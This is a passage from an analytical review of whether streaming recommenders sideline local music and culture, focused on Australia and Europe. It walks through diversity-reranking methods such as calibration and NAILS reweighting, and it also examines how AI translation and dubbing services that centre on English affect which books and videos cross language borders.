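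Two sources misreport the 30% figure. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) describes it as a fall in the number of Australian artists, and the Association of Artist Managers' *Reversing The Decline of Australian Music* (2025) describes it as a fall in how often people streamed them. In the report's data appendix, the number of Australian artists in the top 10,000 falls by a fifth, from 962 to 766, while streams of their music rise slightly, from 7.88 billion to 8.06 billion. Streams of all 10,000 artists grew by half, and about six of every thousand additional streams went to Australians.

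Australians streamed about as much local music in 2024 as in 2021, but much more foreign music. An algorithm that steers people toward foreign music would produce this pattern, but so would people switching from CDs to streaming to hear their old American albums. Streaming services count every play, while plays on CD go uncounted.

Page and Harrington suggest that recommenders recognise the language of a song but not the nationality of the artist, so a Dane gets Danish songs while an Australian gets songs in English, many of them American. In Denmark, they report, 15 of the top 20 songs of 2024 were by Danish artists singing in Danish. They say older recommenders worked from lists of artists with shared fans, which kept local scenes together, whereas newer ones rely more on general popularity and on how the music sounds. Their explanation is plausible, and would account for why Australia,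 Canada and Britain have fared differently from Denmark. But the report has no data on what any service recommended, so the explanation is untested.

### What Spotify's playlists contain

Malik and Morrow studied what Spotify presents to listeners. In February 2025, they used the analytics platform Chartmetric to examine 2.27 million tracks, 12,333 artists and 5,000 playlists from seven English-speaking countries. Human editors made some of the playlists, and Spotify's software made the others. The Victorian Music Development Office commissioned the work.

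The researchers found no evidence that AI was "killing" Australian music, but they found that the software's playlists in every country closely resembled the American ones. The software's playlists drew on a quarter as many different tracks as the editors' playlists, and were less likely to include music from a particular region. Established artists had made 77% of the American tracks in the sample, but 22% of the Australian ones. Limelight's *New research examines Australian music in Spotify algorithms* adds, from the full report, that Spotify has 115 million active users in North America and 12.5 million in Australia, and that there are 28 times as many established American artists as Australian and New Zealand ones.

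Popularity seems to explain these numbers better than nationality does. A recommender that learns mostly from Americans and favors familiar names would leave out most Australian artists even if it never used the artist's country. If so, a simple boost for Australian music might mainly help Australians who are already famous. In 2024, the most-streamed Australian act in Australia was The Wiggles, a long-established children's group, and AC/DC came third.

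Both datasets are weak evidence about cause. Page and Harrington have four years of listening data but no data on recommendations. Malik and Morrow have the contents of playlists at one moment, so they can't show that anything got worse after 2021, or how much people listened to the songs on those playlists. All seven of their countries are English-speaking, so they can't test the idea about language against a country like Denmark. The playlists for Australia might resemble American ones because Australians like American music. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to compare what a service recommended to Australians with what the same people chose for themselves, preferably before and after a change to the recommender.

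Surveys also leave open whether recommenders push aside local works. Spotify's *Striking Gold* reports that 81% of listeners find Australian music visible and easy to explore on streaming platforms. But Creative Australia, the national arts agency, found that 51% of keen music listeners don't consider whether an artist is Australian when they look for something to play. People who pay no attention to an artist's nationality probably wouldn't notice if their recommendations shifted towards American music.

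### Comparing recommendations with listening

*Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) compared recommendations with listening. It used LFM-2b, a public dataset of listening histories from Last.fm, a site where members log what they play on any service or device. The study covered 14.6 million plays by about 13,000 people in 2018 and 2019. It counted a song as domestic if MusicBrainz, an open encyclopedia, listed the artist as coming from the listener's country. American artists accounted for about 40% of plays in the average country and about half in Australia and Canada.

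The researchers then trained two recommenders on samples of these histories and checked the origin of the ten songs each recommended to each person. ItemKNN is an older method based on which songs share listeners, while the newer NeuMF uses a neural network to predict which songs suit each listener. ItemKNN leaned towards domestic music in many countries, but NeuMF leaned towards American music. American artists made up about 40% of German listeners' plays and about 50% of NeuMF's recommendations to them.

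This seems to fit Page and Harrington's story, with the older method keeping local scenes together and the newer one breaking them up. Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, set out to see whether the result would hold with other listeners. They define a recommender's bias as

Bias = (1/M) Σᵤ (R(u) − L(u))

where L(u) is the local share of what user u plays, R(u) is the local share of what the system recommends to u, and M is the number of users. Suppose one listener plays 30% local music and gets four local songs out of ten, a difference of +0.1. Another plays 50% and gets three out of ten, a difference of −0.2. The average is −0.05, a slight bias against local music.

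### The same methods with different listeners

Matrosova and colleagues used the March 2019 listening histories of 10,000 randomly selected Deezer users in each of France, Germany and Brazil. The LFM-2b sample contains only 254 people in France, and their tastes are unusual. Their ten most-played tracks include songs by Portishead, Radiohead and the Verve, and only one by a French artist, who sings in English. Among Deezer users in France, seven of the top ten tracks were by French artists, mostly rappers, and all ten were recent releases. In Brazil, the local share of plays was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as in LFM-2b.

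On the LFM-2b data, the researchers largely reproduced the original study's results. NeuMF was biased against local music in all three countries, and ItemKNN favoured it in Germany and Brazil. With the same settings on the Deezer data, both methods recommended more local music in all three countries than people played.

Both methods learn which songs go together from the listeners in the data, so the results depend on who those listeners are. Last.fm's members are largely English-speaking enthusiasts whose histories contain little local music, so a recommender has few examples of people who like more than one local song. Deezer has many such examples because some of its users play only local music. Matrosova and colleagues suspect that these users explain why Brazil had the strongest bias towards local music in almost every test. The first study's finding about NeuMF therefore comes from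 an unusual group of listeners and is a poor guide to what the method would do on a mass-market service.

The results also depended on choices that the original study had not varied. Training a model on one country's listeners instead of everyone's, or recommending 50 songs instead of ten, could reverse the bias. Repeating the training with a different random start could also reverse it. In one LFM-2b test on French listeners, NeuMF was biased towards local music in some runs and against it in others.

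Then there is the question of who counts as local. A singer born in Algeria who made a career in Paris is French by country of activity and Algerian by country of origin. Matrosova and colleagues tried both definitions, using Deezer's own labels, and also MusicBrainz:

| Deezer users in | Local by country of activity | Local by country of origin | Local by MusicBrainz | Streams with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
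| France | 50% | 34% | 38% | 24–25% |
| Germany | 40% | 30% | 33% | 31–40% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 38% | 59–64% |

The local shares exclude streams with no country label, which are most streams in Brazil. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music when music was labelled by country of activity, but in favour of it when labelled by country of origin. The researchers conclude that improving the labels should come before testing more algorithms, which seems right.

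The Deezer results offer Australians little reassurance. Local music in the three countries studied doesn't have to compete with American music in the same language, and the researchers tested standard academic methods, not Deezer's own recommender. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) does include Australians, but only 193. The researchers used LFM-2b data to simulate 100 rounds of the feedback loop. In each round, each person accepted one of ten recommended songs, and the model was retrained on the result. Local music made up 18% of people's listening at the start. By the last round, it made up about 11% of the NeuMF model's recommendations, while its share of the ItemKNN model's recommendations had stayed close to 18%.

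NeuMF cut the local share of the Australians' listening histories by 34%, while the American share rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. From patterns like this, the researchers infer that songs from third countries replaced much of the local music. They may be right, but these percentages are relative. American music starts at about half of Australians' plays, so a 3% rise is about 1.5 percentage points, which could be a large part of what local music lost. The simulation also uses the same unrepresentative listeners as the 2022 study, and they play only songs that the system recommends.

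In the same study, ItemKNN kept the average local share steady but distorted the mix of countries in individual histories more than any other method. The bias formula can miss this kind of distortion too. If one person plays only Finnish music and another plays none, a recommender that gives both of them half Finnish songs has a bias of zero, even though it suits neither.

### Recommended plays and chosen plays in France

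*A geographical bias in a music streaming market* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating the software's effect. It first compares streams with paid downloads in France in 2017, when both offered similar, huge catalogues. Among the hits, an artist's nationality made no difference to how well a song did on streaming compared with downloads. Outside the charts, American music did better on streaming, at the expense of French music. The gap was widest for songs at least ten years old. Compared with a French song, an old American song had a 34% higher market share on streaming than in downloads. Music outside the charts made up 69% of consumption on paid streaming services, so studies that use only charts miss most of the market.

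That comparison can't show bias by itself. A download counts once no matter how often its owner plays it, whereas every stream counts, so old American songs might do better on streaming just because people like to replay them.

Lumeau and colleagues tested this with about 15 million streams from 2019 by 5,500 French subscribers to a European service. They compared plays that followed a recommendation with plays that people had chosen themselves. If old American songs succeed on streaming because people love them, they should do at least as well among the chosen plays, but they did relatively better among the recommended ones. The effect came from algorithmic recommendations, not from playlists made by the service or by record labels.

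This is decent evidence that the algorithm favoured American music beyond what listeners' own choices would explain. But the recommendations weren't assigned at random, and people may turn to them when they want familiar background music, which includes many old American hits. Algorithmic recommendations also accounted for only 19% of plays, which limits their direct effect on overall listening. The result is consistent with the finding by Villermet and colleagues that Deezer's algorithm leaned away from the biggest stars, since an algorithm can favour American music by recommending obscure American tracks.

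### Hits in local languages

Evidence from music charts is more encouraging. Ferreira and Waldfogel (2013), as described by Lumeau and colleagues, studied weekly charts in 22 countries from 1960 to 2007 and found that the average share of local music rose from 50% in the 1980s to 70% in 2007. They credited digital technology and the music television channels that made separate versions for each country. The result shows that cheaper distribution need not favour the largest country, but it has little to do with recommenders because the data end before streaming took off.

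Evidence from the streaming years points the same way. In *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming*, Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer analysed every stream on Spotify, not just the hits, over five and a half years. They found that the preference for local content grew from 2014 to 2019, reversing an earlier trend. All three worked for Spotify. In Italy, Italian artists had three of the year's top ten songs in 2012, three in 2017 and seven in 2022, according to Can't Get Much Higher's *Your Next Favorite Artist Will Be Your Neighbor*. In *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music 'glocalisation' trends*, Page and Dalla Riva call this rise of domestic artists on global platforms "glocalisation" and find that larger European countries have gained the most. Marginal Revolution's *Music markets remain deglobalized* (2026) excerpts a press report that describes a similar trend from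 Asia to the Americas.

Streaming clearly hasn't wiped out local hits, but it's less clear whether it helped them. Local-language rap became popular in much of Europe during the same years and might have done so without streaming. Streaming charts also count every replay, so a country that switches from counting sales to counting streams may get a different top ten even if tastes haven't changed. Italy's figure did not change between 2012 and 2017, when streaming was beginning to grow.

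### What the European Commission's study found

*Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content* (Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the European Commission and published in April 2026, is the largest recent attempt to measure this in Europe. It reports that 38% of songs in top streaming charts were European, which here means from the EU. Domestic artists accounted for 24% and artists from other EU countries for 14%. *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026), a presentation by Panteia, the consultancy that led the study, puts the remaining 62% under "Non-EU / other". That group includes British songs, so the 62% does not measure American dominance.

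IMPALA's *New EU discoverability study underlines value of diversity* (2026) objects that the EU study relied heavily on public top-chart data, which gives a very incomplete picture of what people discover. IMPALA has an interest in this, since it represents more than 6,000 independent music companies whose artists often sit below the charts. But Lumeau and colleagues did find such a difference between the charts and other music in France.

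The figures for books look worse. On platforms aimed at a global audience, EU titles typically made up less than 10% of the most popular books. Books by a country's own authors did much better on local platforms and on the national storefronts of international ones. A worldwide bestseller list mostly reflects what the largest groups of customers buy, so the low figure is weak evidence that recommenders hide European books. And about 75% of European book sales still happen in physical shops.

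According to Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?*, the study's researchers also directly tested the official recommendation tool of a popular streaming service by feeding it lists of songs. When a list contained no local artists, the share of local songs among the recommendations stayed close to 0% in every country. When they added local songs to the list, the tool recommended more of them, but in some smaller countries that have the same language as a bigger market, the local share of the recommendations remained well below that of the list.

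Because those smaller countries are in roughly Australia's position, this is the best support so far for Page and Harrington's theory about language. But the test covered only one tool, and the recommendations a subscriber sees may draw on much more than a list of songs. The test also shows a limit of the bias formula. If a person has never played a local song and the service never recommends one, the formula gives a bias of zero, even though that person may never find out whether they would have liked any.

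Clarke and colleagues also surveyed listeners, but only a little over 400 across Europe. Of these, 62% felt that algorithms helped them discover new music. Only 27% agreed that streaming services helped them discover music in other languages, and 42% disagreed. Even a random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and if it were spread evenly over the EU's 27 countries, each would have about 15 respondents. The survey can support the broad contrast between new music and music in other languages, but it is too small to compare countries.

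### Less music, fewer stars or closed borders

People who say that local music is losing ground may mean that it makes up a smaller share of what people in a country listen to, that the country has stopped producing stars, or that people in neighbouring countries never hear its music. Any of these can happen without the others.

A country's artists can have a large share of local streams because of two stars, and lose it when those stars go out of fashion. According to Page and Harrington, 104 of the 1,000 most-streamed artists in Australia are Australian, whereas only 78 of the top 1,000 in Canada are Canadian. Among the top 100, however, Canada has eight domestic artists, who get close to a quarter of the streams at that level, while Australia has six, who get 4%. Drake and The Weeknd, who are both in Canada's top ten, probably explain most of the difference.

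Australia's shortage of local stars also predates its debate about algorithms. *Down, and Under Pressure* (Kelly, 2024) traces a decline of local artists in the annual Australian top 100 charts from 2000 to 2023. That period starts years before Spotify existed, so anyone who blames recommenders would need to show that the decline sped up after recommenders arrived. In France, by contrast, local stars kept their position on streaming while French music declined outside the charts.

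People already hear little music from neighbouring countries, and more local hits could leave them hearing even less. On a chart of 200 songs, the Commission study's averages would amount to 48 domestic songs and 28 from the other 26 EU countries combined. Suppose that out of every 100 plays in a country, 30 are of domestic music, 20 of music from neighbouring countries and 50 of American music. If domestic plays rise to 45 and American plays stay at 50, only 5 plays are left for music from neighbouring countries. Under a rule that rewarded services for playing local songs, this change would count as a success.

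Much of what keeps books from reaching readers abroad comes before any recommender is involved. Clarke and colleagues name missing translations and the cost of translation as a main reason European books rarely cross borders. Few people in Poland, for example, can read a Portuguese novel until someone translates it.

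## How a diversity goal is built into a recommender, and what it costs

Once a Portuguese novel is translated into Polish, a bookseller's recommender can affect how likely Polish readers are to find it. Engineers can raise that likelihood in several ways. The mildest adds some variety to each person's list, and the strongest shifts the service's recommendations as a whole towards a mix that someone chose in advance.

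### A bonus for variety

The best-known variety bonus comes from research on search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to make search results less repetitive. Their rule, maximal marginal relevance, builds a list one item at a time. In a recommender, each step adds the item i with the highest value of

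λ · rel(u, i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j)

Here rel(u, i) is user u's predicted interest in item i, the maximum is taken over every item j already on the list, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to predicted interest. An item loses points for its similarity to the listed item it most resembles.

Suppose a listener's top song is an American pop ballad. The candidates for second place are a near-identical ballad, with a predicted interest of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9 to the top song, and a folk song, with an interest of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.2. If λ is 0.7, the ballad scores 0.35 and the folk song 0.43, so the folk song comes second. If λ is 0.9, the ballad comes second, with 0.70 to the folk song's 0.61. The formula doesn't specify λ. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) chose it for a document search test by trying 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on a sample of its data.

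The folk song may well be American too. If the recommender measures similarity by sound, the bonus can produce a list of ten styles from one country. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) makes the same point about search results on disputed questions. Documents on one side can differ widely in wording and argument, so controlling how many come from each side takes an explicit rule about shares, not just the removal of repetition.

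### Matching a person's past mix

Calibration is such a rule, with the shares taken from each user's own history. Harald Steck introduced the term in 2018 with the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A recommender that ranks by predicted interest alone may fill that person's whole list with romances, whereas a calibrated list would be about 70% romance and 30% action. The usual method, as Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, set it out, looks for the list L that maximises

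(1 − λ) · REL(L) − λ · Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q(g)]

REL(L) is the total predicted interest of the items, p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history, and q(g) is its share of the list. λ is now the weight on the mix. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes match. A genre missing from the list would make the divergence infinite, so Steck blends 1% of the user's history into q. With that adjustment and natural logarithms, a list of eight romances and two action films gets a penalty of 0.03, while ten romances get 1.13. The penalty is therefore far larger for leaving out a genre than for including slightly too little of it.

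Calibration serves the preference target better than the pluralism target. Someone who has never played a Welsh song will get none from a calibrated list. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that calibration can even reduce variety for people with a single taste. Calibration also copies a history shaped partly by the service's earlier recommendations, so it may preserve the effects of the feedback loop.

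There is little evidence on how much engagement or satisfaction a recommender loses when it is adjusted for diversity. Of the 53 papers on calibration that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, 88% tested it only on stored data, and one reported a live test. In that test, Klimashevskaia and colleagues calibrated recommendations to each user's past mix of popular and less popular items. Less popular items got more exposure, and the click rate did not fall. In a separate study of 500 people, Alves and colleagues steered participants towards less famous, lower-budget films, and participants did not rate the recommendations as worse. They noticed the change only when the system told them about it. These results suggest that modest adjustments do little to reduce engagement or satisfaction, at least in the short run.

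Spotify has found that a person's past mix of music and podcasts isn't the best guide to engagement. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, describe a system that chooses the balance of the two on the home page according to the user, the device and the time of day. They estimated how often the first recommendation would match what people went on to stream. By that measure, the new system beat a mix based on the user's past 90 days of listening by 7.2% and a fixed mix by only 2.8%, so the fixed mix must have done better than the one based on past listening.

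In a live test against the 90-day version, the new system raised streams per podcast recommendation by 36.6% and total minutes streamed by 1.28%. Spotify adopted it in March 2025. This is good evidence that showing people more of a neglected category doesn't have to reduce engagement. But the categories were music and podcasts, not cultures, and the system learned to choose whichever mix got the most people to press play, so it would cut back a neglected category just as readily if that raised engagement.

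### Guaranteed places

A service that wants to recommend local works to people who have never played them has to set a minimum share itself. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple way to do this. Editors choose categories to promote, such as films by women or films from West Africa. The system builds a promoted list for each user by taking films from each category in turn, starting with the one in each that the user seems most likely to enjoy. It then fills each place in the final list from the user's ordinary recommendations with probability p, and otherwise from the promoted list. If p is 0.7, about three places in ten go to promoted works.

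In a test on stored film ratings, accuracy fell gradually as the share of promoted films rose. The test probably overstates the loss of enjoyment, because it counts a promoted film as a mistake if the user never rated it, even if that user would have loved it.

A minimum share can apply to each list or to all recommendations across the service. If every list of ten must include three local songs, every user sees some. If 30% of all recommendations must be local, the service can meet the target by recommending local songs almost only to people who already like local music. A legal quota that covers only the catalogue guarantees neither a share of each list nor a share of all recommendations.

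### Reweighting the whole output

NAILS, a method from July 2026, aims at a target for the whole service. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, leave the trained model alone and adjust its predictions afterwards:

p̃(i | u) = w(i) · p(i | u) / Z(u), where w(i) = Σ p(c | i) · p̃(c) / p(c)

The term p(i | u) is the model's original probability that user u will choose item i. Category c's current share of the model's predictions across all users is p(c), and p̃(c) is the share the service wants. The term p(c | i) is 1 if the item belongs to the category, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between if the label is uncertain. Z(u) rescales each user's probabilities so that they add up to 1.

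Suppose local music has 10% of the total and the target is 30%. Every local song gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and every other song gets 70/90, or about 0.78. For a user whose predictions are 20% local, the local part becomes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the rest 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.62. After rescaling, local music has 0.6 / 1.22, or about 49%. The same weights give very different results for different people:

| User's local share before | User's local share after |
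|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 79% |

Recommendations change most for people who already like local music. The user at 20% gains 29 percentage points and may find it too much, while the user at 2% gains five and may hardly notice. The extra local songs mostly go to people who tend to play them, which probably limits the loss in engagement but makes this a poor way to find local music a new audience.

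The overall share may also miss the target. Suppose four users play 20% local music and five play 2%, for an average of 10%. If the target is 30%, reweighting raises the average to only about 26%. If instead one person in ten plays only local music and the others play none, reweighting changes nothing and the average stays at 10%. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula would hit the target exactly only if the mix of users also shifted towards people who like the promoted category, but in practice Kruse and colleagues hold that mix fixed.

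A service therefore has to measure the result and adjust the weights. For the nine users, reaching 30% means favouring local songs over others by about 5 to 1 instead of 3.9 to 1, which gives the two groups local shares of about 56% and 9%. These are shares of probability, so someone whose predictions are 9% local may see no local songs if the service shows only the ten highest-scoring ones.

### The test on Danish news

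Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on news data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, covering more than a million users and 125,000 articles. They tried two targets, one matching the mix of topics in the pool of articles editors had selected and the other giving every topic an equal share.

Any loss of accuracy was measured by how reliably the system ranked articles that readers had clicked above those they had not. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved this ranking, while moving towards equal shares generally made it worse. The editors' mix was a fairly easy target because the system was already choosing from the editors' pool. Tripling the share of local music on a service would be a bigger change.

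The researchers also applied Steck's calibration method to the same targets, to try to give every reader the target mix. With the editors' mix as the target, calibration cut the average divergence of readers' top-ten lists from 3.80 to 0.50, while the standard version of NAILS cut it only to 3.42. Across all readers together, though, NAILS came closer to the editors' mix than calibration did. NAILS lets readers' lists differ, which is an advantage if the goal is a mix across the whole audience and a weakness if every reader is supposed to see some of each topic.

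Stronger correction did not always help. When the target was equal shares, the average divergence under standard NAILS fell from 4.87 to 3.16 at 30% strength, then rose to 4.03 near full strength. The share of available articles that appeared on at least one reader's list fell from 88% to 74%. A likely reason is that heavy weights on rare topics filled the lists with the same few articles.

NAILS takes little compute to run because it only adds a number to each item's score, and a service could change the target without retraining anything. But Kruse and colleagues tested it on stored clicks, not on live readers, so they couldn't tell whether readers would return less often or come to like the topics they began to see more often.

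### Counting shared experience

Every method so far leaves open whether people should encounter the same parts of a culture. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, proposed a metric for this, which the team of Andres Ferraro, Gustavo Ferreira, Fernando Diaz and Georgina Born developed further in the 2023 paper. Commonality is high when a recommender makes every user familiar with the categories that editors have chosen. For user u and category g, familiarity is

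F(u, g) = Σ (1 − γ) γᵏ⁻¹ · R(u, k, g)

R(u, k, g) is the fraction of the category's works that appear in the first k places of the user's list. The sum runs over k, the place where the user might stop looking, and γ sets how far down users tend to look. The commonality of the category is the product of F(u, g) over all users.

Multiplying viewers' familiarity scores makes the metric very sensitive to low scores, so a service can't make up for neglecting two viewers by showing a third nearly everything. If three viewers each have a familiarity of 0.3 with a collection of West African films, the average is 0.3 and the product is 0.027. If one has 0.88 and the others have 0.01 each, the average is still 0.3, but the product is about 300 times smaller.

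Commonality differs from variety within each person's list. A service could give each viewer a varied list and still show the West African films to only one of them. Conversely, if everyone sees the same collection, commonality is high even if the rest of each list is monotonous.

The idea comes from public service broadcasting. Broadcasters such as the BBC and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation are supposed to address the whole population and reflect the different groups within it. Ferraro and colleagues argue that people in a diverse democracy need some shared cultural experience, and that minorities need the majority to know their culture. They cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who wrote that the quality of life of black people and ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about "the black experience". A recommender that sends black British films only to black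 British viewers does nothing to spread that knowledge. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose the categories with help from communities that know the works, and to answer to those communities.

The formula captures only part of this idea. It measures familiarity with a category, so two viewers can score equally well after seeing entirely different West African films, which would give them little to talk about. It also assumes that everyone starts with no knowledge of the category, and that seeing a title in a list creates familiarity even if the viewer never watches the film.

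When the team ranked existing recommenders for films, music and books by commonality, the order was much the same as when they were ranked by variety within lists (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85, where 1 means identical order). The metric would probably matter more for a recommender designed to create shared experience. For films and books, accuracy was almost unrelated to commonality, so improving a recommender's predictions alone is unlikely to produce shared experience.

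### Four weeks of electronic music

Exposure is more useful if it changes what people are willing to hear. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2024) tested whether it does with 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music. In the middle four weeks of the 12-week study, participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday, 20 in all. One group heard a different genre each time, from ambient to techno, while the other heard only trance. The analysis covers the 94 people who took part regularly.

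Participants said whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day, which gave a score from 0 to 5. Openness rose slightly during the four weeks of listening, but the evidence for the rise is weak (p = 0.10). A month after the mixes stopped, the difference from the start was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The median score was 4 throughout.

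Variety made no significant difference to openness. The proportion scoring at least 3 rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group, and chance could easily produce the difference between those increases. The abstract says diversity increased openness, which is more than these results support.

Variety did increase curiosity. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, against 9 in the trance group. People in the varied group also became more convinced that electronic music has many styles. They seemed to dislike more of the sessions, although the difference in ratings was not significant. Some opened the playlists even after sessions that most of the group disliked, so a service that judged those mixes by ratings alone might drop them too early.

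The trial had no group that heard no music, so taking part may itself have caused some of the changes. Participants were mostly young, knew they were in a study, and were paid to listen attentively, whereas most people stream music while doing something else. The openness score measures what people said they would do, not what they later played. Still, Porcaro and colleagues sensibly advise designers to offer variety but repeat unfamiliar music often enough for people to get used to it.

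### How the goal fails

All the methods that set shares rely on labels, which are often missing, as they were for most Deezer streams in Brazil. Suppose local music makes up 20% of recommendations, but half of it has no label. The service measures 10% and, to reach its target of 30%, triples the weight of the labelled local songs and multiplies the weight of everything else by 0.78. It treats the unlabelled local songs as foreign, so their share falls from 10% to about 8%. If small record companies and self-releasing musicians have the worst data, the policy will hurt many of the people it should help. A service can also raise its score by changing definitions, for example by counting artists by country of activity instead of country of origin.

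NAILS gives every local song the same weight, so a local star who was ten times as likely to be recommended as a local newcomer remains ten times as likely. A service could triple its local share largely by showing the same few hits to more people. Preventing this requires a second target, such as one for new artists or for the number of different local artists people see.

Token placement is even easier, and checking a service's compliance by counting songs would miss it. If three of ten songs are local, the share is 30% wherever they appear. But people look at the top of a list most, so Feijer and colleagues' formula allows a weight for each place. If the first place counts 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, three local songs get 11% of the exposure at the bottom of the list and 63% at the top.

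Works can also get prominent places and still go unplayed. If a service retrains its model on the resulting skips, the model will predict that people don't want local music. Suppose the local share of its predictions, before weighting, falls from 10% to 8%. The weight needed to reach a 30% target then rises from 3 to 3.75. If the service keeps the old weights, listeners with that 8% share get 25% local music instead of 30%, and the share may shrink again at the next retraining.

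## AI translation and which works cross language borders

Reweighting and guaranteed places can only help works that people understand. Choosing what to translate, and into which languages, therefore selects works before a recommender scores them, and it rules out most books. Amazon (2025, updated June 2026) says that historically less than 5% of the titles on Amazon.com have been available in more than one language. Clarke and colleagues say that English editions are relatively cheap and easy to find, which gives English a further advantage over smaller languages.

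### From the author's file to the shop

A publisher that wants to bring out a foreign novel normally buys the rights, hires a translator and pays for months of work before selling a copy. Kindle Translate, a trial service for people who publish their own e-books through Amazon, is free to authors. Amazon's *Getting Started with Kindle Translate* and related help pages describe how it works:

1. Amazon's rules determine which books qualify. The original must be in English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and Amazon excludes books that are already translations.
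2. The author picks the new languages and sets the price.
3. Software translates the text, the title and the other book details within 24 hours.
4. An automatic check, which Amazon's *Kindle Translate Quality* says covers fidelity, writing style and idiom, blocks translations that score too low.
5. The author reads a preview or skips it.
6. The new edition goes on sale within about three days, with a label that identifies it as a Kindle Translate title. The author can advertise it and add it to Amazon's subscription library, and the shop's recommender can start learning who reads it.

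A translation can thus reach customers before any person has read it. Even an author who previews the translation can't judge it without knowing the new language.

The AI part of translating a book is now very cheap. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to draft, review and revise translations of the openings of 15 novels, about 115,000 words in all. Their subscriptions to two AI services cost $400 for the entire experiment.

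Some publishers have a translator correct a machine-translated draft, which is called post-editing. *To MT or not to MT* (Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas, 2025) reports that publishers defend this practice for genres they consider less literary, such as crime and romance. The publishers have given no data on how it affects readers or translators' incomes.

### English in the middle

Every language pair in Amazon's announcement includes English, so a Spanish author can have a novel translated into English but not into French. The author can't go through English either, because the English edition is a translation, and translations don't qualify. The service covers ten of the 30 possible translation directions among its six languages.

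YouTube's automatic dubbing also centers on English. At first it dubbed English videos into eight languages, and videos in those languages only into English. By May 2026 it covered 27 languages, according to YouTube (2026). YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing* lists Arabic, Bengali, Dutch and many other languages for dubbing English videos, but only English for dubbing Bengali videos. The publishers' schemes that Ferstler and colleagues mention also translate into English. Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, announced AI-assisted translation of a limited number of its books in 2024, and the Japanese publisher Shogakukan released an app with AI-assisted translations of light novels for readers in the United States and Canada.

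To see how this affects the choice of books, suppose authors have written 1,000 books in English and 100 in each of five other languages, and all these authors use the service.

| Books available to | No translation | Pairs with English only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English readers | 1,000 | 1,500, of which 1,000 English | 1,500, of which 1,000 English |
| Spanish readers | 100 | 1,100, of which 1,000 English | 1,500, of which 1,000 English |

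With English-only pairs, English readers gain 500 books from five languages. Spanish readers gain 1,000 books, ten times as many as they had, but all of them come from English, and books first written in Spanish fall from 100% of their catalogue to 9%. Everyone has more choice, but Spanish authors must compete with the new books at home, and Spanish readers still get no German or Italian books. Adding the missing pairs would fix only the last of these problems.

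Dubbing also affects what the recommender learns. YouTube picks the default soundtrack from a viewer's watch history, so a bilingual person who mostly watches in English may hear a Mexican video in English unless they change the setting. Slator's *YouTube Rolls Out Multilingual 'Expressive Speech' for AI Dubbing* reports that viewers of dubbed versions watch for about 75% as long, on average, as viewers of the original. That is a lot for an audience that would otherwise have understood nothing, but a recommender that scores videos by predicted watch time would tend to rank a video people watch for six minutes dubbed below one they watch for eight minutes in the original language.

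### How the translations read in 2026

Ferstler and colleagues asked 15 keen readers to compare AI translations of recent novels with the published human ones. The novels were translated into English, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. Each person read about 8,000 words of a book in both versions, without knowing which was which, and did the same for a second book. After a day's break, they compared the two versions of the same text side by side, in passages of about 300 words.

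After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. In comparisons of individual passages, they preferred it in 522 of 772, or 68%, a statistically significant difference. They couldn't reliably identify the AI version, guessing correctly 17 times out of 30. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they believed the version they liked better was the human one.

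Readers also marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages, against 12% of the human ones. The share of passages in which they preferred the AI version ranged from 4% to 88% across books, so readers can prefer AI to a bad human translation. The experiment tested only the openings of acclaimed books, and it used models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

When asked which version had the more varied or expressive vocabulary, readers chose the human translation 18 times and the AI translation 10 times, with two ties. This is weak evidence that AI narrows vocabulary, because the difference wasn't statistically significant and the question measured readers' impressions rather than the number of different words. Comparing two versions of one book also can't show whether AI makes different books sound alike. A single model could repeat the same few habits in every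 novel it translates, whereas human translators have thousands of different habits. Translated fiction as a whole might then become more uniform even if each book read well enough, just as a recommender can give everyone a varied list and still reduce aggregate diversity.

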